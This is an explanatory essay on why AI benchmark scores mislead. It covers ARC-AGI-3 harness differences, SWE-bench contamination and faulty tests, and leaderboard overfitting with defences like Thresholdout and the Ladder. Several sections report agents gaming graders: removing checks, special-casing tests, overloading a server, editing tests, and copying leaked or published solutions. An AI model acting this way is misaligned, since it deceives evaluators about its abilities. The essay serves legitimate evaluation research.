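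Anyone can play 25 of the games, and a system can win these by storing strategies. Hacker News' *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a repost of ARC Prize's leaderboard, lists a general-purpose agent at 5.2%. ARC Prize's own demonstration, which had as much human knowledge built into it as possible, has 95.3%. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, claims a perfect score for an agent running GPT-5.6, and 96.42% for the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash after it had read manuals written by the GPT-5.6 agent. The benchmark was meant to test whether a system can discover the rules, and reading a manual removes the need to do so.

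Such strategies may fail completely on another game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using hand-written supporting software, scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is good evidence that the games differ enough for a stored strategy to fail, though it comes from only two games.

The overall difference between the hidden and public games is harder to judge. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, so it expects higher scores on the semi-private games and allows a difference of up to 15 points. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored higher on the public games, with 13.3% compared with an official score of 7.8%. Familiarity with the public games could explain this, but so could chance, since completing one more of the 25 games efficiently adds four points.

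### Two scores for one model

A harness is the software that passes a model a description of a game's screen and passes the model's chosen action back to the game. In July 2026, OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness made its models forget. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its record of past moves and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

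OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results on two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also lets a model use its developer's features for managing memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published when the model came out in September 2026, gives the model's scores on the semi-private games with both harnesses. "Effort" here is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

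| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At high effort, the harnesses differ by 45 points. ARC Prize runs each test once, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. The single run may be why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little.

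Astra played the same hidden games on both harnesses, so the extra points can't come from more familiar material. They show how much Astra depends on remembering its own reasoning, and that it was better able to work out these games than its 62.7% score suggested. This is another case of a system losing points on a held-out test for a reason other than gaming the test or lacking the ability.

The Provider Adapter also differs from the hand-written software that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, because it supplies memory rather than strategies for particular games. ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. Both are right, but about different claims, so a reader only needs to know which harness produced a score.

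Many people compared scores across the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the improvement was about 55 points rather than 92, which is still large for a few months.

Neither of Astra's scores rules out preparation as an explanation. ARC-AGI-3 had been public for five months, and a developer could have trained a model on many games in the same style. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A player could do this by inferring rules quickly, or by having practised similar games enough to recognise how each one works in fewer moves. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress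 towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world.

### How new is an unseen game?

A test item can be unseen in several ways, and each leaves the solver with different things to reuse.

| What is new | What the solver may already know | What it can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The display of a known level | The rules and the layout | A stored sequence of moves, if it recognises the level |
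| A level of a known game | The rules | A routine written for those rules |
| A puzzle or game in a known format | The format and common ideas | Practice on similar items |
| A different kind of task | General knowledge | General methods for learning |

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) tested the first two of these separately, using 20 unpublished games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. Each game had 6 to 12 levels and ten display templates, which changed the colours, the geometry and how objects were drawn, but not the rules. For each game, he held out five templates and about half the levels, always including the last. He also started some episodes after a few random moves, so that a sequence of moves memorised from the normal starting position would no longer work.

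One group of players, small neural networks trained on the visible levels, solved at most 11% of episodes on the held-out levels. Even on levels they had trained on, their scores fell by 34 to 79 percentage points when the display changed. The networks were large enough to play the held-out levels, because they could learn them when Lehmann trained the networks on those levels directly. So they had learned what particular levels looked like, and a test that held out only levels would not have shown how shallow this learning was.

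Four leading language models wrote Python programs to play the same games, and the programs solved 97% to 100% of episodes on the held-out levels. Lehmann acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, because the language models read the games' source code while the networks saw only some levels. The language models had not seen the games before, but they did not have to discover the rules, so the near-perfect scores are no evidence about the ability that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

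The same language models' programs solved only 43% to 75% of episodes on held-out levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The models may have known those games already, but the games are harder than the private ones. An evaluator who subtracted the private score from the public score would get a negative number and might conclude that nothing had leaked. As with SpecBench's compiler, the gap between scores on two sets is hard to interpret unless the sets are equally difficult.

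In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use 20 text games with hidden rules that are hard to guess. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard does not help. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can use what happened in earlier attempts. Ten of the games are identical on every attempt, so an agent that finds a good sequence of moves can repeat it. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change while the rule stays the same. The researchers found that agents can learn more slowly in the changing games, and weaker models tend to lose more.

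They also ran some models with no memory of earlier attempts. Kimi K3's score rose by only 0.3 points (out of 100) between its early and late attempts without memory, compared with 16.9 points when it had full records of earlier attempts. The model was the same in both cases, so nearly all of the larger improvement must come from its experience with the game. A single final score can't separate what the model learned during the test from what it knew beforehand. The same comparison would be useful for ARC-AGI-3, where a prepared model should start well and an unprepared one should start badly and improve.

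Learn2Play Bench is also a rough check on whether gains on ARC-AGI-3 carry over to a different kind of game. On its text games, GPT-6 Astra averaged 56.1, Claude Opus 5 53.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.1. Their official ARC-AGI-3 scores are 62.7% (using the Standard harness), 30.2% and 7.8%. The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, which would be surprising if the newer ones had only practised on coloured grids. But this compares only three models, and practice at discovering hidden rules could help with both benchmarks.

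The Decoder reports that independent tests suggest narrower gains for Opus 5 than its ARC-AGI-3 score does. Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. If Anthropic trained the model on similar games, the score would still be evidence that Opus 5 can play new games of this kind, but weaker evidence that it could handle kinds it wasn't trained on.

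## SWE-bench and other tests whose answers were already available

Training a model on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 prepares it for that kind of task. A model may also have seen the hidden tasks themselves, because many evaluators build tests from material that has been on the internet for years. A simple formula shows how much this can matter.

Suppose a model already has the answers to a share q of the held-out tasks and solves a share c of the rest by its own ability. Its score is

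s = q + (1 − q)c.

With 100 tasks, q = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the model passes 50 tasks from memory and 20 of the other 50, so it scores 0.70. An evaluator who believes the answers were secret will take 0.70 as the model's ability.

Contamination inflates a score by s − c, which equals q(1 − c), so it raises weak models' scores most. With q = 0.5, a model with an ability of 0.4 gains 30 points and a model with an ability of 0.9 gains 5. Their scores then differ by 25 points, although their abilities differ by 50.

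The formula assumes the memorised tasks are a random selection, which they may not be. Suppose a model could solve 40 of 100 tasks unaided and has memorised the answers to 50. It scores 50 if those 50 include all 40 tasks it could have solved anyway, and 90 if they include none of them.

### SWE-bench Verified and its hidden tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 public Python projects and consists of an issue, in which someone reports a fault or asks for a feature, and the change the project's developers made to resolve it. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the change, and has to write its own solution.

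The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other passes on the old code and is run again to check that the solution has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, assigning three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

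SWE-bench hides its tests only while the model is working. The issues, the developers' solutions and the tests were already public, in projects whose code many AI companies use for training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. One is that many of the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%).

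In 49 of these, the tests require implementation details that the issue does not mention. One issue asks that the diagram-drawing tool in pylint, a Python code checker, read type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original developer chose, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 problems, the tests check for features beyond those the issue describes. For example, one change to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the model sees the description of only one. The remaining seven problems have various other faults.

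The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, well above an earlier estimate of 5–10% given on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The remaining 362 problems are unlikely to have this fault, since o3 solved them consistently, but their tests could be too easy to pass.

### What the models remembered

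OpenAI's other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. A good programmer who didn't already know about the parameter would probably have failed these tests, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django added it around version 4.1.

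To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the correct solutions, so another model checked whether it had revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some problems or solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash described the issue and wrote out the corrected line of code.

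The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker than it looks. Claude quoted several lines of code and the comment above them word for word, but the developers' solution deleted those lines. They were in the old version of the file, which every model receives with the problem. Claude had clearly memorised the file and knew which part had changed, but GPT-5's question had already described the change.

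OpenAI doesn't say what share of the solutions the models remembered, so its results give no value for q. They do show how the benchmark can err in both directions. If a share b of the problems rejects every honest solution, and a remembered solution always passes, the formula becomes

s = q + (1 − q)(1 − b)c.

If b = 0.164, a model that can really solve 80% of such problems scores about 67% when it has memorised none of the solutions. If it has memorised 40% of them, it scores about 80%, which matches its true ability. Two equally capable models can therefore differ by 13 points because one has memorised more solutions. This is an extreme case, since a model can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires.

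OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 30 problems, so the 31 near-impossible problems could account for all of it. But OpenAI does not show that the gain came from these problems, so its evidence supports a warning about exposure better than it supports an estimate of how much exposure raised scores.

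### Later estimates of the effect

To estimate how much memory contributes to scores, *BenchChecker* (October 2026) removes the cases its tool identifies as contaminated and recalculates the scores of the ten leading submissions. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value, enough to reduce a score of 70% to about 62%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, they fell by up to 55.9%.

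The drops were larger on harder problems. On SWE-bench Verified, they exceeded 20% for problems rated at one to four hours of work and were below 10% for quicker ones. *BenchChecker* takes this as a sign that models rely more on memory as problems get harder. That may be true, but the formula gives the same pattern even if models remember easy and hard problems equally often. With q = 0.1, removing the remembered problems lowers the score by about 2% of its value when c is 0.8 and by about 19% when c is 0.3.

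A correct guess can also look like memorisation. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models identified the correct file path up to 76% of the time for the benchmark's projects and up to 53% of the time for other files. The second figure suggests that models can often work out a path without having seen it, so only part of the 76% is evidence of contamination. The paper also summarises a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, which found that the issue or its comments already contained the answer in 32.67% of successful solutions, so a model could produce those without having memorised them.

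*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a more careful design. Human experts split each issue into pieces and reveal them to the model in order, from most general to most specific. The model cannot see the project's files. If it describes the developers' solution after reading only a vague first piece, it can't have deduced it from the later ones.

Some evaluators now check for copying before they publish a score. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation from its headline SWE-bench figures for Claude Opus 4.7. *SWE Atlas* is also a benchmark built on public code, with new task descriptions written by experts. Its researchers compared the agents' solutions with the originals and found too little overlap for word-for-word copying. Like the memorisation screen in MirrorCode, this comparison can miss solutions that were remembered less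 exactly.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. Its problems are longer, and OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. No model could reproduce a complete solution word for word. In July, the company withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and put the number at 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

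Some tests still require details that the task never mentions, and some task descriptions are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two. The audit also found tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Faulty tests can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is, even without contamination.

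The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks were sound and about 30 more had tests that were too easy, a total of about 561. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that OpenAI considers broken in some other way. It may have inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, memorised the answers in training, or found them during the test.

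The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the project's commit history, the record of successive changes to its code. The benchmark's designers had hidden the tests, but agents could still read the solutions in that history.

### Answers in the working environment

NIST's evaluation centre, CAISI, used an AI tool to search its old evaluation records for such cases and checked the successful ones by hand. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the project, distinguish solution contamination from grader gaming, where a model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

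In the SWE-bench Verified tests, CAISI gave the agents internet access so that they could install the software they needed. o3 twice used it to look up a later version of the project in which the bug had already been fixed. In five other cases, o4-mini passed by removing a check from the code or adding special logic for the tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a secret string, GPT-5 found published solutions three times and o3 once. CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left one of the secret strings in a file that agents could read.

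| CAISI's benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of records, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The high figure for CVE-Bench comes from tasks where the agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a server. The scoring for some of these tasks checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so models overloaded it with data instead.

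These figures are minimums because the tool may have missed some cases, but solution contamination at the rate found on SWE-bench Verified would raise a score by only about a tenth of a point. The search could not detect training-data contamination, since a model that remembers a solution does not need to look it up. CAISI also found many more attempts to cheat than successes. Every model tried to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench task, but none succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the evaluation program restores them before scoring.

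### An exposed answer is not always a used one

An available answer spoils an agent's score only if the agent uses it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore audited 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. They asked whether the evaluation exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the resulting score was misleading.

In one task from the AutoLab benchmark, an agent has to train the smallest neural network it can that still predicts accurately on held-out positions from a simple board game. The designers had left both the positions and their correct labels in the agent's working environment. A program that returned the stored labels, with no network at all, would have earned a perfect score for accuracy and the maximum for small size. The records do not show that any agent did this, so Shao and colleagues report the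 exposure without accusing the agent of cheating.

A second AutoLab task asks for a fast way to match the rows of two tables. The agent could read the expected results here too, but it wrote a genuine program without using them.

In their audit, Shao and colleagues report "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, but this counts all 24 of the 36 tasks that had a shortcut, including those the agent solved without using it. For SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, they found shortcuts in 21.7% and 10.8% of the records they selected. They had selected records that looked suspicious, so neither figure is an estimate for the whole benchmark.

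The evidence is stronger for Frontier Science, a set of research questions. The audit found misleading scores in 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%), usually because the agent had located the scientific paper behind the question and copied from it. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850, while the others averaged 0.403. The AI judge that classified the runs was fairly reliable, missing 9 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagging 2 of 12 genuine solutions in a sample that people had labelled.

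### How often agents open a planted answer

CAISI's low rates might mean that agents rarely look for answers, or that there were usually none to find. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) separated these possibilities in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by making answers available in every task. They used Terminal Bench, which tests whether agents can do practical work on a computer, and added a folder called "admin" to each of its 89 tasks, containing the correct solution and the hidden tests. Monitoring software recorded every time an agent opened these files.

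Five agents attempted every task with different instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the solution or the tests.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

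The general warning was that the environment might contain a vulnerability and that agents should avoid it. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, because an evaluator who knew exactly where the leak was would remove it. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points, but each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

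The rates without a warning are harder to interpret, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, and programmers normally read the tests in a project. In one run, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. That hardly counts as hacking, but the score is still contaminated, because the agent had seen the reference solution before it finished.

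All these rates are lower bounds on reward hacking, because the monitor detects only the planted leak. They are not lower bounds on score inflation, since an agent may open a file and gain nothing from it. They also do not show how often agents cheat on ordinary benchmarks, where most tasks do not come with a folder of answers.

Other tests rank the same models differently. On ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by going against the problem statement, four of these models passed that way on 78–100% of tasks, but on EvilGenie they hacked at most 2%. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on Terminal Bench and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. How often a model reads an exposed answer therefore has to be measured separately from how often it writes a fake solution.

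### Closing the leaks

Most leaks in the working environment are straightforward to fix. For the board-game task, Shao and colleagues recommend creating the held-out positions and labels in a separate environment that scores the finished work, which keeps both off the agent's machine. For timed tasks, they recommend a new secret input for every trial, because an agent could store the result for a repeated input.

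Tests built from a project's past need two further precautions. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes every change made to the project after the date of the issue. Running without network access can make a few problems unusable. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its system, and says that such problems typically include tests that need the network.

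Evaluators should also read the records of what agents did. Telling agents not to cheat helps but is not enough, as the Terminal Bench results show, and searching the records can reveal leaks that the designers had not thought of. The leaked settings in the GPU kernel tasks were in the written instructions, so isolation would not have helped.

None of this removes answers that a model learned in training. OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with a password and marking them with distinctive strings, which developers can search for to filter the benchmarks out of training data. These measures come too late for a benchmark that has been public for years, so the evaluator needs new questions.

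### Building a holdout after the fact

If a model does worse on new questions than on old ones, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. *Benchmark Inflation*, a 2024 study, offered a way to tell which by using a "retro-holdout", a new set of questions so similar to a public set that the two could have come from the same source.

The researchers chose TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They had to leave out the questions that its creators had chosen because an early version of GPT-3 got them wrong. That model was no longer available, so nobody could select new questions in the same way. The researchers instead wrote new questions to match one category of those that remained, and wrote them all by hand so that no language model would influence the result.

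They then checked the new set against the old one in four ways:

- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release answered both sets. They could not have memorised either, so they should have done equally well on both, and their scores differed by between 1.2 and 3.3 points.
- A language model trained to tell the old questions from the new ones was right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
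- A statistical comparison of the questions' meanings found no significant difference, although the result was close to the threshold.
- People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, slightly less often than by guessing.

The researchers revised the questions until they passed all four checks, then tested 20 newer models. Some scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public questions than on the revised ones. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4.

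An evaluator who has a clean set of new questions can use the contamination formula in reverse to estimate q, the share of public answers the model remembered. The score on the new questions estimates c, the score on the public questions is s, and q = (s − c)/(1 − c). If a model scores 56% on the public questions and 40% on the new ones, q is about 27%. If it scores 85% and 69%, the gap is also 16 points, but q is about 52%.

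The estimate depends on how well the two sets match. The researchers found no difference in their checks, but the check on difficulty was not very sensitive. For two of the three older models, the margin of error was 7 or 8 points, which is large compared with the inflation the study reports. Older models are also weaker, and a weak model may score equally badly on two sets even if a stronger model would score better on one of them. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by giving the older models worked examples and several chances to answer.

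Zhang and colleagues had made a similar comparison in the same year with GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new questions resembling those in GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. They found drops in accuracy of up to 13%, mainly among openly released models. *Benchmark Inflation* applied its own checks to the 50 GSM1k questions then available and found that a trained model could distinguish them from GSM8k questions slightly better than chance. This leaves some doubt about whether the drops came entirely from memorisation, though questions can differ in style without differing in difficulty.

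Later researchers have been more cautious about what causes such gaps. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists three possibilities. The model may have memorised the public items, its developer may have trained it on that type of task, or the holdout may test a different mixture of skills. A well-matched retro-holdout largely rules out the third, but, like ARC Prize's comparison of public and semi-private scores, it cannot detect training on the task type.

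A retro-holdout is also useful for only a limited time. Parts of the new TruthfulQA set went online in January 2024, and its authors vouch for its use only with models whose training data ends before then.

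## Kaggle and the reusable holdout: what repeated scoring gives away

A test can become less reliable even if its questions and answers never go online. Producers can learn about the hidden items by adjusting their work in response to repeated scores. This is called adaptive reuse, and it can seriously undermine the test even when nobody is trying to cheat.

### A classifier built from random numbers

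In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who wants to predict a yes-or-no label from 10,000 numerical attributes. They generated 20,000 rows of data and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. All the attributes and labels were random, so no method could be right more than half the time on new data.

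The analyst follows an ordinary routine. She measures each attribute's correlation with the label on the training set and again on the holdout set. She keeps the attribute if the two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation of the correlations that arise by chance with 10,000 rows. Of the attributes she kept, she takes the 500 with the largest training correlations, adds up their values (reversing those with negative correlations) and predicts the label from the sign of the total.

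This classifier was right over 63% of the time on both the training set and the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50%. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times and the results hardly varied, so one unusual sample does not explain the gap.

The 63% follows from simple arithmetic. An attribute passes both checks by chance about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. On the holdout set, these have an average correlation of about 0.0153 in the direction the classifier uses. No single attribute looks suspicious, but because the correlations all point in that direction, they add up to about 7.6 over 500 attributes. The standard deviation of the total is about √500, or 22.4. A normally distributed quantity with that mean and standard deviation is positive about 63% of the time.

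If she had used the holdout set only once, to score the finished classifier, the score would have been about 50%. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and checking, would not have helped, because she would still be choosing attributes and judging the result on the same rows.

### Thresholdout

The same paper offers a remedy called Thresholdout, a procedure that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can query the holdout set only through Thresholdout. The evaluator sets a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget for the number of times the procedure may reveal a holdout result. For each query, which might be the accuracy of a classifier or the correlation of one attribute, Thresholdout takes these steps:

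1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise it calculates the result on the training set and on the holdout set, and compares the difference with the threshold, to which it has added some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training result, which the analyst already knew.
4. If the difference is above it, it returns the holdout result with further noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

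Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of the training set and 79% of the holdout set. Thresholdout will usually return 80%, and the analyst learns only that the two results are close. If the holdout accuracy is 60%, it returns a figure near 60% and uses up one unit of the budget.

In the experiment with random labels, a typical attribute's correlations with the label in the training and holdout sets differed by about 0.014, well below the threshold of 0.04. For most attributes the analyst therefore got her own training result back, so her choices depended very little on the holdout set and the false 63% accuracy disappeared. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes slightly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier, so the protection had not hidden everything useful.

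The method loses some precision, since an answer can be off by as much as the threshold, and the evaluator has to replace the holdout set when the budget runs out. In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. The experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, but its success is evidence that the method works in practice.

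### Climbing a leaderboard without looking at the data

Thresholdout has to run each query on the training set too, so a competition host that receives only a list of answers can't use it. Kaggle, the best-known host of machine-learning competitions, receives only predictions. Entrants get the test items without labels and submit predictions for all of them. Kaggle scores one part immediately for a public leaderboard and withholds the scores on the rest until the end, when it uses them to pick the winner.

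*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant can climb the public leaderboard with no skill. The entrant submits many random lists of yes-or-no labels and keeps those that score at least 50%. The final submission gives each item the label it has in most of the kept lists.

Their simulation used 12,000 items, and the public leaderboard scored 4,000 of them. A random list's accuracy on 4,000 items typically differs from 50% by about 0.6 points, so the kept lists average about 50.6%. A vote among the roughly 500 lists kept from 1,000 submissions should reach about 61% on the public items, by the same arithmetic as in the experiment with random attributes. It stays at 50% on the other 8,000 because no score depended on them. The entrant doesn't need to know which items are public.

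Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation grows at least in proportion to the square root of the ratio of submissions to public items. With 4,000 public items, their proof holds even if scores are off by up to about 1.6 percentage points, so Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places was much too fine to stop the attack.

Some scoring formulas reveal even more. One is log-loss, which penalises each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability the entrant gave to the true label. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill used log-loss scores to work out hidden labels in a Kaggle competition on cancer screening. He got a perfect score in the first stage and ranked fourth of 848 entrants.

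One score can reveal several labels. Suppose an entrant gives "yes" a probability of 2/3 for one item, 4/5 for another and 1/2 for all the rest. The total penalty is ln 2 higher if the first label is "no" than if it is "yes", and 2 ln 2 higher if the second is "no". The four possible combinations of these two labels therefore give four different totals, so the entrant can work out both labels from one submission.

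### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, compares each submission's score with the entrant's best so far. If the new score beats it by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. If not, the leaderboard repeats the previous best, so the entrant can't tell whether the attempt was slightly better or much worse.

In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two submissions' scores. On a test of 4,000 items, if exactly one of the two submissions is right on 10% of the items, the new one has to get about 20 more items right, or half a percentage point.

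The Ladder resists the random-list attack because new best scores soon become rare. Among 1,000 random lists, only about seven score higher than every list before them, so the entrant can identify seven or fewer good lists instead of 500. In the simulation, the bias was no larger than the luckiest random list would produce by itself. For any strategy, the error grows at most with the cube root of log(submissions)/items, so extra submissions add very little error.

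Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. It changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder would not have disrupted an honest competition, but not that the competition needed it, since there was little overfitting under Kaggle's ordinary scoring.

The Ladder requires organisers to identify who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the method, which improved the error bound for n test items from a rate of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. With 10,000 items, ignoring constants, the bound falls from about 0.046 to 0.025.

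### How much a search loop can learn

A program that searches for better code by testing one version after another is in the same position as a Kaggle entrant. *Gaming Without an Attacker*, the study of GPU kernels tuned to the settings they were scored on, bounds how far the final score of such a search can be trusted.

Suppose the search receives k bits of feedback in all, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer such as "the new version is better". There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so the search can only ever test a limited number of programs, at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ including the starting one. The evaluator can treat these as if someone had written them all down before drawing the test. A standard inequality limits the chance that any one of them scores far above its true average on N random instances, and multiplying by the number of programs covers them all. The result is a radius

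r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)),

where B is the range of possible scores and β is the accepted probability of error. With probability at least 1 − β, the true average of the final program is no more than r below its measured score.

For ten rounds with one bit per round, three test instances and β = 0.05, the radius is about 1.33B. This is larger than the range of scores, so the measured score provides no guarantee. In the kernel experiment, the models also received detailed results at each setting, which Gallego counts as 1,920 bits over ten rounds.

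| Feedback during the search | Radius with 3 instances | Instances needed for a radius of 0.1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 0.78B | about 185 |
| One bit per round (k = 10) | 1.33B | about 530 |
| Detailed results (k = 1,920) | 14.9B | about 67,000 |

Judging by the top row, which follows from the same formula, most of the problem in the one-bit case seems to come from having only three instances. Ten bits of feedback roughly triple the number of instances required, and detailed feedback multiplies it by more than 350.

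The bound covers the worst case, so a score can be accurate even when the bound is too loose to be useful. Most of the faster kernels in Gallego's experiment kept a gain at the held-out setting. The formula also assumes that the evaluator draws instances at random, but the kernel tasks used a few fixed settings, so the formula only illustrates the danger in that experiment and doesn't measure it.

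Gallego also describes an attack that comes within a constant factor of the bound. It assumes that a program can recognise which of m equally common groups a test instance belongs to, and can perform better or worse by σ on any chosen group. The search arranges the groups in pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does better on one group and worse on the other, and compares its score with that of a neutral program. The comparison shows which group has more instances in the test.

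The final program does better on the more common group of each pair and worse on the other. Over all possible instances, its gains and losses cancel, so it is no better than the neutral program. But after only m/2 comparisons, its expected score on the N test instances is too high by at least (σ/8)√(m/N), if m is at most N/4.

With 48 instances, 12 groups and the largest possible σ (B/2), the search needs six comparisons. The formula then guarantees an expected inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and simulations gave about 14 points.

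GPU kernels can recognise instances in this way, either by checking for particular values or by sorting values into ranges. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, a program that used ranges inflated its score more than 45 times as much as one that checked for individual values.

### What happened in 120 competitions

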